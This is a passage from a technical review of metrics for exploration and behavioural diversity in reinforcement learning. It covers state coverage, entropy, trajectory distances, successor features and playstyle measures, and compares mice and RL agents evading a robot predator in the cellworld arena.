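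$$\text{cov} = \left(\sum_s \frac{1}{N(s)+\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. With $\lambda = 1$, an unvisited state adds 1 to the sum and a state with 99 visits adds 0.01, so the score depends mostly on how many states the agent never reached. The paper argues that uniform coverage of a very large space may be infeasible or wasteful, and that it is better to count only states that a set of demonstrations visits with at least a certain probability. That makes sense for a robot arm, because most of its possible movements are useless, but the score then depends on who gave the demonstrations.

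### When the measures disagree

Yang and colleagues compared coverage with normalised entropy while testing methods for exploring without a reward, using 20 seeds per method. In their grid worlds, every method reached full coverage, so coverage could no longer distinguish them. Their entropies still differed substantially because some methods kept returning to the same few regions.

Entropy can also mislead by falling while an agent is still exploring. This happened during training with the paper's own method, in a task where the agent swings a pendulum. To reach the rare positions, the agent has to build momentum by swinging through the common ones again and again.

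The gap between a random policy and the best method is also wider on coverage than on entropy. Averaged over training and across most of the environments, the random policy scored 0.40 on coverage against 0.86 for the best method, which is less than half as high, and 0.71 on entropy against 0.89, which is about four-fifths as high. This is largely because entropy uses a logarithm. On a 50-by-50 grid, an agent that spreads its time evenly over only a tenth of the cells gets a normalised entropy of 0.71. An entropy score that looks high therefore needs a baseline for comparison.

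Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four exploration bonuses in small grid worlds and measured coverage both by the agent's position and by the distinct observations it received. The two measures differ in an empty room, because many positions produce the same view. One of the bonuses, DIAYN, trains a set of behaviours that a second network can distinguish by the states they visit. When observations were simple grid codes, agents that started from DIAYN's behaviours and then trained on the task had the highest coverage by both measures in three of the four environments. However, they generally had the worst returns, and their heat maps showed visits concentrated in corners and other easily recognised places.

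Kayal and colleagues also recorded policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice of action. This does not measure exploration, because an agent can act very randomly and stay in one room. In their heat maps, agents given a bonus for random actions sometimes remained confined to certain regions. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* also distinguishes action randomness from exploration. Its claims concern the randomness of actions, and it found no consistent improvement over SAC in state entropy.

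### How choices of method change the result

Cell size can determine which policies look alike. In the two-corridor maze, a researcher could treat each lane separately, merge the two lanes, or treat each corridor as one large cell.

| Grid | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cells | 25%, 3.32 bits | 50%, 4.32 bits | 50%, 4.32 bits |
| 20 cells (lanes merged) | 50%, 3.32 bits | 100%, 4.32 bits | 50%, 3.32 bits |
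| 2 cells (one per corridor) | 50%, 0 bits | 100%, 1 bit | 50%, 0 bits |

On the coarser grids, C matches A, and B differs from both by using a second corridor. Those grids are better for predicting what happens when a corridor closes, but they can't show that C would get around an obstacle in A's lane. The same path also covers a smaller share of a finer grid. A straight path across a square room covers 10 percent of a 10-by-10 grid and 2 percent of a 50-by-50 one, so coverage figures from different grids aren't comparable.

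The number of episodes matters most when behaviour is noisy. Suppose that A has a 1 percent chance at each step of slipping into the neighbouring lane for one cell. Its expected coverage then depends on how long somebody watches:

| Episodes recorded | At least 1 visit | At least 10 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 23% |
| 100 | 41% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% |

After 2,000 episodes, a policy that stays in its lane 99 percent of the time has the same coverage as C, and the threshold of ten visits no longer filters out accidental visits. A threshold set as a share of all visits, such as half a percent, would still filter them out however long the recording. Entropy is much less sensitive to these visits and rises only from 3.32 to 3.40 bits.

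Entropy estimates tend to be too low when the recording is short. One episode of B looks exactly like one episode of an agent that always takes the same corridor, and gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. Two episodes give 3.82 bits on average, still below the true 4.32. Statisticians have corrections for this, but the best one depends on the data. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) compared nine estimators on sequences in which each value depends on the one before, as an agent's positions do. The estimator that did best overall was not the one that did best in an earlier comparison on uniformly distributed sequences.

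Measured coverage also depends on how a study combines its episodes. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) calculates the share of positions visited within a single trajectory, and *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* averages coverage over episodes. By either method, A, B and C all score 25 percent, because every crossing passes through ten of the 40 cells. Only pooling the episodes shows that B and C use more of the maze than A.

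Pooling across training runs is a mistake, though. If five runs learn to always go left and five learn to always go right, each run covers 25 percent of the maze, but their combined map covers 50 percent and looks just like B's. Han and colleagues avoid this by drawing each density map from the best-performing model, but this hides how much the runs vary. For the numbers, it is better to calculate coverage for each run and report the average and the spread.

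Visits during training also differ from visits afterwards. An agent might try every cell in its first thousand episodes and then settle on A's route. Its coverage would be 100 percent over training but 25 percent for the finished policy. Pratticò and colleagues warn that exploration methods often produce a final policy that keeps to a small region. Kayal and colleagues count visits throughout training, which suits their question of how agents find a reward, but those counts wouldn't show what the trained agents could do if the maze changed.

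The choice of state variables can change how policies rank. Suppose a predator waits in one of the two corridors, each equally often, and the agent can see which. Policy B still chooses a corridor by coin toss. A more sensible policy always takes the corridor without the predator, in the same lane as B would. The two policies have identical position densities, with 50 percent coverage and 4.32 bits of entropy. If the researcher adds the predator's location to the state, there are 80 combinations of cell and predator location. B visits 40 of them and has an entropy of 5.32 bits, while the sensible policy visits 20 and has an entropy of 4.32 bits. Position alone does not show the reaction to the predator, and adding the predator's location gives the policy that reacts a lower score. Camera images present a more basic problem, since nearly every image is unique and, as Yang and colleagues point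 out, visit counts become almost uniform.

An untrained policy that picks a random corridor and then a random lane at each step would cover all 40 cells and reach the maximum entropy of 5.32 bits, but it would walk into the predator's corridor half the time. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the agent also does well at its task.

Finally, like the occupancy measure, the state density does not record the order in which a policy visits states. Suppose that a policy D picks a lane of the left corridor at random at the entrance and then stays in it. Its heat map is identical to C's, with an overlap of 100 percent and a total variation distance of zero, but an obstacle in one lane would stop D in half of its episodes, while C would get past it. Hazan and colleagues use a classical result that for every policy with memory, some policy without memory produces the same state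 density. No measure calculated from the density alone can therefore show whether an agent's choices depend on what it did earlier.

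## Diversity of trajectories and distance between policies

Unlike state density, trajectories preserve the order of the states, so comparing them can distinguish policy C from policy D. C picks a lane at every step and can produce 1,024 trajectories, while D keeps the lane it picks at the entrance and can produce only two. To compare trajectories, a researcher needs a way to measure how different two of them are and has to decide which policy or policies to take them from.

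### Within a policy, between policies and across a population

The variety within one policy is the average distance between two of its episodes:

$$\text{Div}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \tau' \sim \pi}\left[d(\tau, \tau')\right]$$

Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are independent episodes, and $d$ is the chosen distance between episodes. The distance between two policies compares the episodes of one with those of the other. The variety across a population summarises the distances among many policies, such as the final policies of ten training runs.

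A high value on one of these measures does not imply a high value on another. Ten copies of C produce trajectories that vary from episode to episode, but the population has no variety because the policies are identical. Conversely, a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right can each repeat a single trajectory in every episode and still have no corridor cells in common.

Simply averaging the distance between two policies' episodes mixes these quantities up. Suppose the two corridors are 10 units apart. Two copies of B end up in different corridors half the time, so their episodes are 5 units apart on average, even though the policies are the same. Subtracting the variety within each policy fixes this:

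$$E(\pi_1, \pi_2) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[d(\tau_1, \tau_2)\right] - \text{Div}(\pi_1) - \text{Div}(\pi_2)$$

Statisticians call this the energy distance. It is 2 × 5 − 5 − 5 = 0 for two copies of B and 2 × 5 − 0 − 5 = 5 for A and B.

### Comparing two trajectories

The simplest choice for $d$ is the pointwise distance, which is the average gap between the two agents' positions at the same step:

$$d(\tau, \tau') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x'_t \rVert$$

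If neighbouring lanes are 1 unit apart, the four policies compare as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trajectories | 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Entropy over trajectories | 0 bits | 1 bit | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| Average pointwise distance between episodes | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routes, counted by corridor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

C appears by far the most varied when we count trajectories. Pointwise distance ranks B first, because switching corridors moves the agent much further than switching lanes. C and D tie again, because the average depends only on the distribution of the agent's positions at each step. They differ in the spread of the distances. Two episodes of D are either identical or 1 unit apart, while 89 percent of pairs from C are between 0.3 and 0.7 apart.

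Pointwise distance also penalises differences in timing. If one agent waits for three steps in the first cell and then follows the same path as another, it stays three cells behind for most of the way, and the average gap over the first ten steps is 2.4 cells. Dynamic time warping removes this effect by letting one trajectory pause while the other catches up, and finding the alignment with the smallest total gap:

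$$W(i,j) = \lVert x_i - x'_j \rVert + \min\{W(i-1,j),\ W(i,j-1),\ W(i-1,j-1)\}$$

$W(i,j)$ is the time-warping distance between the first $i$ steps of one trajectory and the first $j$ steps of the other. For the two agents above, the distance between the full trajectories is 0. Ignoring the wait is useful for comparing routes, but if the agent was waiting for a predator to pass, the measure leaves out an important part of its behaviour.

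Clustering groups similar trajectories and counts each group as one route. One simple method links any two trajectories that are closer than a threshold and treats all trajectories connected by such links as a group. Two of C's trajectories that differ in one lane choice are 0.1 apart, so with a threshold of 0.5, chains of small differences join all 1,024 into a single route. D's two trajectories are 1 unit apart, so the same threshold gives D two routes and makes it look more varied than C. With a threshold of 5, C and D have one route each and B has two. Labelling trajectories by corridor gives the same counts without a threshold, but it requires already knowing that the corridors are what matters.

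Labels also make entropy easy to calculate. The D3IL benchmark (2024), which tests whether robots that learn from human demonstrations reproduce the variety in them, gives each episode a behaviour label from a fixed list. The entropy of the labels, scaled from 0 to 1, is high when the robot uses all the behaviours about equally often. The benchmark can also calculate the entropy separately for each starting situation and average the results. In the maze where a predator waits in one of the corridors, this average would distinguish B from a policy that always takes the corridor without the predator. Both policies use the two corridors equally often overall, so both have an overall entropy of 1. But once the predator's position is fixed, the policy that avoids it always takes the same corridor and scores 0, while B still scores 1.

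### Searching for revealing episodes

A deterministic policy that always starts from the same place in an unchanging maze repeats the same episode, so there are no different episodes to compare. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) varies the starting position and uses an evolutionary search to find starts that lead to informative episodes.

1. Draw ten random starting positions and write each as a string of bits.
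2. Run the frozen policy from each start and record the episode, dropping consecutive repeats of the same state.
3. Score each episode by how much it differs from the others in the pool.
4. Make new starts by splicing the bit strings of two high-scoring starts, or by flipping one bit of an existing start.
5. Run and score the new starts, keep the best ten overall, and repeat for 40 generations.

The score has three ingredients. Local diversity is the episode's coverage of the $|P|$ available positions:

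$$D_l(\tau) = \frac{|\{s \in \tau\}|}{|P|}$$

Global diversity is the distance to the most similar episode in the pool $\mathcal{T}$, divided by the largest possible distance between two positions, $d_{\max}$:

$$D_g(\tau, \mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \min_{\kappa \in \mathcal{T},\ \kappa \neq \tau} \delta(\tau, \kappa), \qquad \delta(\tau, \kappa) = \frac{1}{|\tau| + |\kappa|}\left(\sum_{x \in \tau} \ell(x, \kappa) + \sum_{y \in \kappa} \ell(y, \tau)\right)$$

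Here $\kappa$ is another episode in the pool, and $\ell(x, \kappa)$ is the distance from position $x$ to the nearest point of $\kappa$. This works for episodes of different lengths, but it ignores direction, so the distance between a path and its reverse is zero.

Certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{s,a \in \tau} \pi(a \mid s)$$

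With ten choices per crossing, A has a certainty of 1, B has 0.95 because only its first choice is random, and C has 0.5.

The full score adds global diversity to the gap between the episode and its closest match in local diversity and certainty:

$$F(\tau, \mathcal{T}) = D_g(\tau, \mathcal{T}) + \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau) \\ C(\tau) \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t) \\ C(t) \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert$$

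For example, if an episode has a local diversity of 0.10 and a certainty of 0.95, and its closest match has 0.25 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. With a global diversity of 0.30, the score is 0.55. Altmann and colleagues want the search to find uncertain episodes, since those may end in failure, but the score also rises when certainty is unusually high.

The first test of REACT used an open grid where the agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per step. Training was stopped early, just after the agent had learned to reach the goal from its single starting position. From there, it took 16 steps and earned 34. Random starts also mostly produced high returns. REACT's starts produced more evenly spread returns, and in some episodes the agent never reached the goal. On a second grid with holes, a policy that succeeded from its usual start fell into holes from some other starts.

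Altmann and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a target and compared versions of its policy after 100,000, 3 million and 5 million training steps. In the ordinary test, returns improved slightly with training, from about −1.8 to −1.6. Random starts showed no informative difference between the versions. In the episodes that REACT found, returns became more variable with training and their median fell. The researchers suggest that the longer-trained policies had overfitted to the training task.

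The 2025 follow-up by Altmann and colleagues added a numerical measure called fidelity, which is how far the returns of the selected episodes lie from their average, with longer episodes given more weight. The table compares REACT with random starts and with a search for high fidelity.

| Policy | REACT | Random starts | Search for fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
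| Robot arm, 50,000 steps | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

REACT had the highest fidelity on the first three policies but scored worse than random starts on the last two. For the most trained arm, a low score partly reflects how good the policy was, because it reached the target from almost anywhere and its returns had little room to vary. REACT's episodes still covered more of the workspace than the others. Fidelity is based on returns, so it misses differences that returns do not show.

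Global diversity seems to account for most of the full score's performance. Used alone, it slightly beat the full score on the open grid and beat it on the least trained arm. Local diversity alone produced fidelity near zero on both grids.

A pool of varied episodes doesn't show that the policy itself is varied. Trajectories that start in opposite corners can be far apart even if the agent walks straight to the goal from each. The method is better at showing what a policy does in places it rarely visits. For example, a researcher could start policy A in the right-hand corridor, where its normal episodes provide no evidence. But both papers keep the grid layouts fixed, so their searches wouldn't show what A does when it meets a new wall.

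### Successor features

To compare whole policies, researchers often summarise each one as a list of numbers. They choose features of a state or action, such as being in the left corridor or touching an object, and calculate how much of each feature the policy accumulates:

$$\psi^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $\psi^{\pi}$ contains the policy's successor features. The distance between two policies is the ordinary distance between their successor features. If there is one feature for every state-action pair, the successor features are the occupancy measure. Using fewer features merges states the researcher considers equivalent.

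Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) use long-run averages instead of discounted sums in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*. They also tried discounting, but it put too much weight on the start of each trajectory and led to less variety over the rest.

Each policy can be described by two features, the shares of corridor time spent on the left and on the right. A and C both have (1, 0), B has (0.5, 0.5), and an agent that always goes right has (0, 1). The distance is 0 between A and C and 0.71 between A and B, which is the distinction that matters if a corridor closes. If every cell has its own feature instead, A is equally far from B and C.

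As with the occupancy measure, the expected return is a weighted sum of the successor features if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. These averages also discard order, so an agent that spent half of every episode in each corridor would have the same successor features as B.

A population also needs a rule for combining the distances. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, average each policy's squared distance to its nearest neighbour:

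$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \neq i} \lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2$$

If five policies always take the left corridor and five always take the right, the distance from each policy to its nearest neighbor is 0, because every policy has an exact duplicate. The average squared distance over all 45 pairs is 1.11, because the 25 pairs that take different corridors each have a squared distance of 2. It's worth reporting both measures, since the zero suggests that some policies are redundant and the nonzero average shows that the population has more than one strategy.

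Zahavy and colleagues used successor features to train policies one at a time, requiring each to differ from the earlier ones while earning at least 90 percent of the first policy's reward. A simulated dog trained repeatedly without the diversity term always stood on four legs. With the term, it learned several ways of standing on three legs. They judged the variety by watching the policies move, and noted that their field has no agreed measure of diversity.

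### Playstyle

Successor features require somebody to choose the features. Lin (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, instead builds on a measure called Playstyle Distance, which compares how two players act in similar situations. It turns game screens into a limited number of discrete states, finds the states that occur in both players' recordings, and compares the actions they took there. In its simplest form it is

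$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|S_A \cap S_B|} \sum_{s \in S_A \cap S_B} D\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_B(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the states each player visited and $D$ is a distance between their action frequencies. Unlike the divergence that Hussing and colleagues calculated between training runs, this needs only recordings, so it also works for human players.

A plain average over shared states can hide an important choice. Policies A and B share the entrance and the ten left-hand cells that A uses. They act differently only at the entrance, where the total variation distance between their choices is 0.5. The average distance over all eleven states is only about 0.05. The average also leaves out states that only one player visited. Lin's refinements include the overlap between the two sets of states, several levels of coarseness for the states, and a similarity scale based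 on human perception.

Lin tested whether the measure could match a sample of play to the right style. In two racing games and seven Atari games, accuracy exceeded 90 percent with fewer than 512 observation-action pairs, which is less than half an episode. This is better evidence than most diversity measures have, because the correct style was known. It shows that the differences are recognisable, but they may not affect how the agent copes with a change.

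Lin (2025) places the measures in a broader framework in the doctoral dissertation *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*. Lin argues for combining differences in how players make decisions with differences in the outcomes, and uses playstyle similarity to count the distinct trajectories an agent produces.

### Scores under many rewards

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, compare policies by how well they score on many different goals. A language model writes reward functions as short programs, and each reward gets its own policy. The researchers then test every policy under every reward, which gives a table with entries

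$$F[i,j] = \text{score of policy } i \text{ under reward } j$$

Because the rewards use different scales, they stretch each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Row $i$ of the result, $\mathbf{f}_i$, is the policy's profile. Behavioural diversity is the average cosine distance between profiles:

$$\text{BD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{f}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{f}_j \rVert}\right)$$

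Suppose one reward increases with time spent in the left corridor and another with time spent in the right. The always-left policy has the profile (1, 0), the always-right policy has (0, 1), and B has (0.5, 0.5). The distance between the first two is 1, and each is 0.29 from B, so the average pairwise distance is 0.53.

When the rewards are weighted sums of features, these scores can be computed directly from the successor features. But Habitats also allows rewards that depend on what happened earlier in the episode. For example, a reward for changing lanes would separate C from D.

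The measure uses cosine distance, which ignores the size of a profile. The distance is therefore zero between a policy that scores 0.2 on every reward and one that scores 1 on every reward. Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 can also exaggerate trivial differences, because scores between 0.90 and 0.91 get spread over the whole range.

In Habitats, one language model, the planner, takes the whole table as input and identifies the kinds of reward the population lacks, and another writes them. Final diversity averaged 0.38 across a card game and three simulated control tasks, with three seeds each, compared with 0.22 without the planner and 0.16 when rewards were generated independently. The simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. In one run of the card game, a versatile policy outperformed several specialists at their own goals and displaced them, which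 temporarily reduced the population's diversity.

Bolouri and colleagues point out that each method's diversity is calculated on the rewards that method generated, so the three figures don't share a scale. They therefore also compared the policies on ten new card tasks. A controller that learned to choose among 15 frozen Habitats policies beat policies trained from scratch in 62 percent of comparisons, with half as many training episodes on the new tasks. For the other two methods, the figures were 53 and 47 percent.

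### Why training for diversity can fail

A population of policies may lack variety even when training explicitly rewards variety. Braun and colleagues studied this with robots that had to steer a rod through a maze, push a cube, press a button or flip a cube. They began with Domino, a method that maximises the distance between the policies' successor features while keeping returns near-optimal.

On the button task, the policies from a single Domino training run often all pressed the button with the same part of the robot's arm, though the part differed between runs. Other solutions therefore existed, but the diversity reward often didn't produce more than one within a run.

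Braun and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration. In standard training, the robot tries small variations on what it already does. To press the button with its elbow instead of its hand, it has to change its whole movement, and the movements in between may miss the button or hit the box and incur a penalty. The robot therefore rarely finds the alternative, so the diversity reward rarely gets a chance to reinforce it.

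In the solution's first stage, an evolutionary algorithm adjusts smooth curves that describe the robot's commands over an entire episode, looking for curves that differ from each other and still earn high returns. The second stage trains policies that can react to what happens, using equal amounts of data from the movements found in the first stage and from the policies' own experience. Over five seeds, diversity was 1.5 times that of the strongest alternative with similar returns. The diversity reward was still necessary, because without it the policies converged again in the second stage.

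DIAYN failed for a different reason. It rewards behaviours that a second network can distinguish, and the robot could earn this reward by holding its joints at different angles in empty space, without affecting the cube or the button.

### Noise, failure and the choice of distance

A diversity score is only as meaningful as the distance it uses, as the DIAYN result illustrates. Braun and colleagues chose features such as contact forces and the path of the cube, and a different choice could have made DIAYN's policies look varied. Every measure depends on such a choice, including the one in Habitats, which replaces hand-picked features with rewards from a language model. Researchers can limit the problem by choosing the distance before they see the results and checking whether the ranking holds under a second reasonable distance.

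Random noise also increases measured diversity. If A has the same 1 percent chance of slipping into the neighbouring lane as in the coverage example, it has 1,024 possible trajectories, as many as C. Its entropy over trajectories rises only to 0.8 bits, compared with C's 10, but a broken motor that produced the same movements as C's deliberate-looking lane changes would also score 10 bits. Short recordings also make the measurements noisy. Between two sets of ten episodes from B, the share of left turns differs by 18 percentage points on average. It is therefore useful to compare two recordings of the same policy, and to take a distance between policies seriously only if it is clearly larger than the distance between those recordings.

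Failure can raise the score too, because there are usually many more ways to get lost than to reach the goal. An audit such as REACT is meant to find those failures, but researchers who want a set of useful policies need to exclude them, so Zahavy and colleagues require each policy to earn at least 90 percent of the best reward. For the same reason, Habitats keeps a policy only if it beats a random policy and no other policy does better on that policy's own reward.

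Adding diversity to the reward is riskier. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a diversity bonus can rank a worse policy above a better one. They study single choices, including answers from language models, but their example translates easily to a maze. Suppose the left and right corridors each earn 1 and a dead end earns 0. The developer draws several choices from the policy and multiplies the reward of each by the share of the others that differ from it. The expected score is

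$$\sum_a p_a\, r_a\, (1 - p_a)$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of choice $a$ and $r_a$ its reward. A policy that goes left 99 percent of the time and otherwise enters the dead end has an expected reward of 0.99 but scores only 0.0099. One that picks the left corridor and the dead end equally often has an expected reward of 0.5 and scores 0.25.

An even split between the two good corridors still scores highest, unless the developer multiplies the average reward of the whole sample by its average diversity. In that case, with samples of four, the highest-scoring policy enters the dead end about 9 percent of the time.

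GX-Chen and colleagues propose treating variety as a response to uncertainty about the reward. Their method draws several choices from the policy, scores the best of them under each possible reward, and averages those scores. Suppose that one of the two corridors will be closed and nobody knows which. With a single attempt, always going left and B each succeed half the time. With two independent attempts, always going left still scores 0.5, but B scores 0.75. The policy that splits its choices between left and the dead end scores 0.375, so it no longer benefits from being varied.

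One test on mathematics problems used four rewards, each requiring a correct answer in a different length range. After ordinary training, a small language model wrote mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while training with the new method produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. Unlike a diversity bonus, the new method requires the developer to specify the possible rewards and how likely each one is.

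## Survival under pursuit, tested with mice and agents

A survival rate is the share of episodes in which a pursuer fails to catch the agent. It shows whether the agent's movements keep it out of at least one kind of danger, which a map of visited places or a count of routes can't show. The main evidence comes from an arena called cellworld, where a group at Northwestern University has tested live mice and planning programs against a robot predator, and reinforcement-learning agents against a simulated copy of the robot.

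### The arena and its robot

*A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) describes cellworld, an arena built to study how mice avoid a threat in a space more like a natural one than the usual laboratory maze. The arena is a hexagon 2.34 metres across at its widest. Its floor has 331 hexagonal cells about 11 centimetres apart, slightly more than the length of a mouse. Magnets in the cells hold obstacles in place, so researchers can quickly rearrange them. A mouse crosses the arena for a drink of water, then returns through a chute to the start, where it gets another drink and can set off again.

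One setting, called entropy, controls the clutter. If obstacles fill a share $p$ of the cells, the entropy is

$$e = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An empty arena has an entropy of 0 and a half-full one has an entropy of 1. A program adds obstacles at random until the arena reaches the chosen entropy, and rejects layouts that cut off part of the floor. The main experiments used an entropy of 0.5, which is roughly 36 obstacles, or 11 percent of the cells.

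A layout's entropy depends only on the number of obstacles, so a checkerboard scores the same as a random scatter. Lai and colleagues therefore also measured how much the view varies from place to place. They counted the cells visible from each open cell and calculated the entropy of those counts, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is 0 in an empty arena, where every cell has the same view, and high where long sight lines mix with hiding places. Random layouts peaked at about 0.80, which was also the most common value in samples from a satellite image of savanna in Botswana. The layout the mice faced scored 0.74, while several classic laboratory mazes scored 0.17 or less.

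The robot follows a fixed rule:

- If the mouse is visible, drive to the cell where it was last seen.
- If the mouse is hidden, pick a random cell that is also out of view and drive there.
- If the mouse comes within 32 centimetres, fire two puffs of air, then wait at least half a second before attacking again.

Four overhead cameras track the mouse and the robot, which has no camera of its own, and a computer works out what would be visible from the robot's position in every direction. If the line of sight passes very close to an obstacle, the robot waits half a second before chasing, so a mouse can peek round a corner without being chased immediately. White noise covers the sound of the motors, and the researchers clean the arena between animals to remove smells, so the mice have to rely mainly on sight.

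### Mice with and without the robot

Eight thirsty mice learned to cross the cluttered arena, first alone and then with the robot, and then spent five days without it. The table shows how their behaviour changed once the robot was gone.

| | Robot present | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings per 30-minute session | 27.0 | 57.6 |
| Route clusters per mouse | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance from the nearest cluster | 17.6 cm | 8.1 cm |
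| Route length (the shortest possible is 234 cm) | 420 cm | 340 cm |
| Speed | 68.2 cm/s | 114.8 cm/s |
| Pauses near the entrance, per crossing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Pauses longer than 2 seconds, per crossing | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To count routes, Lai and colleagues reduced each path to 100 points spaced evenly along the length of the arena. A path joined the nearest cluster if it lay within 23.4 centimetres of that cluster's average path, and otherwise started a new one. They then discarded any cluster with fewer than 10 percent of the paths. The count therefore covers only a mouse's regular routes, not a detour it took once to escape. The distance from the nearest cluster partly makes up for this, because it rises when a mouse strays from its usual routes.

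Practice may explain part of the difference, because the phase without the robot always came last and the mice had also taken varied routes while first learning the arena. The obstacles mattered too, since a threat alone doesn't produce varied routes. In an open arena, two other mice responded to the robot by running fast along one wall or the other.

The mice feared the air puffs rather than the robot itself. In a pilot study with two mice, the typical distance between mouse and robot shortly after a close approach was 93 centimetres with the puffs on and 25.5 centimetres with them off. With the puffs off, a mouse climbed onto the moving robot.

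Lai and colleagues also describe two more elaborate behaviours, which all eight mice showed. In "peeking", a mouse hides its body behind an obstacle and looks out at the robot before choosing a route. In "baiting", a mouse lets the robot see it, retreats towards the entrance and waits. When the robot comes close, the mouse dashes past it along an open path, usually by the north wall, and reaches the water.

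The evidence for these behaviours is weaker than the figures in the table. The researchers picked out 15 examples of peeking and 10 of baiting by hand, and don't report how often either occurred. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for baiting, in which the mouse meets the robot, freezes in fear, and runs when the robot gets close. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether mice retreat more often than chance to places that draw the robot away from the goal.

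### A planning program that matched the mice

An earlier study, *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), used the same kind of arena to set a target for computer programs. It defined survival as reaching the goal without receiving a puff. Two mice survived 86 percent of 230 runs. If the runs were independent, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 81 and 90 percent, but two animals give little information about how much mice differ.

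The researchers then used two planning programs to control a simulated mouse. Both programs had a map of the obstacles and a model of the predator's behaviour. At each move, they simulated possible sequences of actions, called branches, and picked a move that led to good outcomes. A standard method, POMCP, needed 175,000 branches per decision to match the mice. The new method, TLPPO, needed about 100, because it searched only routes between places where the surroundings change sharply from enclosed to open.

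A mouse crosses one cell in about 150 milliseconds, which gave the programs time for about 1,000 branches. When each program controlled a robot prey in the real arena for 100 episodes, only TLPPO survived about as often as the mice.

This was a useful result for planning, but it also shows that a survival rate is weak evidence of how an agent survives. A program that searches possible futures with a ready-made model of its pursuer can score the same as an animal that had to learn about the pursuer by meeting it. Espinosa and colleagues did not compare the mice's routes with the program's, so the matching scores don't establish that the two used similar strategies.

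### A simulated mouse trained by reinforcement learning

Han and colleagues made that comparison for reinforcement learning. They built a simulated cellworld in which the predator follows the same rule of chasing and searching. The predator starts each episode at a random place outside the agent's field of view. At each quarter-second step, the agent receives ten numbers, including its own position and direction, its distance from the goal and, if the predator is in view, the predator's position. The agent then picks a point to move towards or stays where it is.

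The main agent uses TD-MPC2, a method that learns to predict the results of the agent's actions. It plans three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the return beyond that. The agent trained for 100,000 steps, about seven hours of simulated time.

Mice reached the goal without capture in 86 percent of runs, and the reinforcement-learning agents did so in about 80 percent. Their behaviour differed far more than their success rates. The mice visited 77 percent of the arena, while the agents visited 21.3 percent. About 70 percent of mouse trajectories followed the walls, and none of the agents' did. The areas they visited overlapped by 20.9 percent.

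The low overlap comes mostly from the agent's low coverage. If the figure is the Jaccard similarity of the visited cells, an agent that visits 21.3 percent of the arena could reach an overlap of at most 28 percent with the mice, even if it entered only cells that the mice visited. An overlap of 20.9 percent would mean that the mice also visited about four-fifths of the agent's cells.

The definition of wall-following is also fairly loose, requiring more than 70 percent of a trajectory's states to lie within 0.1 arena widths of the wall, a band that covers about 41 percent of the floor. The mouse figure is still somewhat surprising, because Lai and colleagues found that the robot disrupted wall-running in the cluttered arena and that mice returned to it once the robot was gone. Differences in the definition or the set of recordings could explain this, but the two papers don't establish whether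 they do.

The mice and the agent differed more clearly in how often they waited. Han and colleagues counted a trajectory as waiting if the animal or agent moved less than 0.1 arena widths within the first six steps. Mice waited in 27.7 percent of trajectories and the agent in none. The agent finished in 7.09 steps on average, compared with 14.04 for the mice. Two other common algorithms, DQN and SAC, eventually learned similarly direct behaviour, so this behaviour was not unique to TD-MPC2.

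To compare actions as well as places, the researchers trained another policy to imitate the recorded mice. The average KL divergence between the imitator's choices and the agent's was 6.44. In natural-log units, this means the agent typically gave the imitator's actions about 600 times less probability than the imitator did. The imitator learned from a limited set of recordings, so it only approximates a mouse.

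### Two changes that made the agent more cautious

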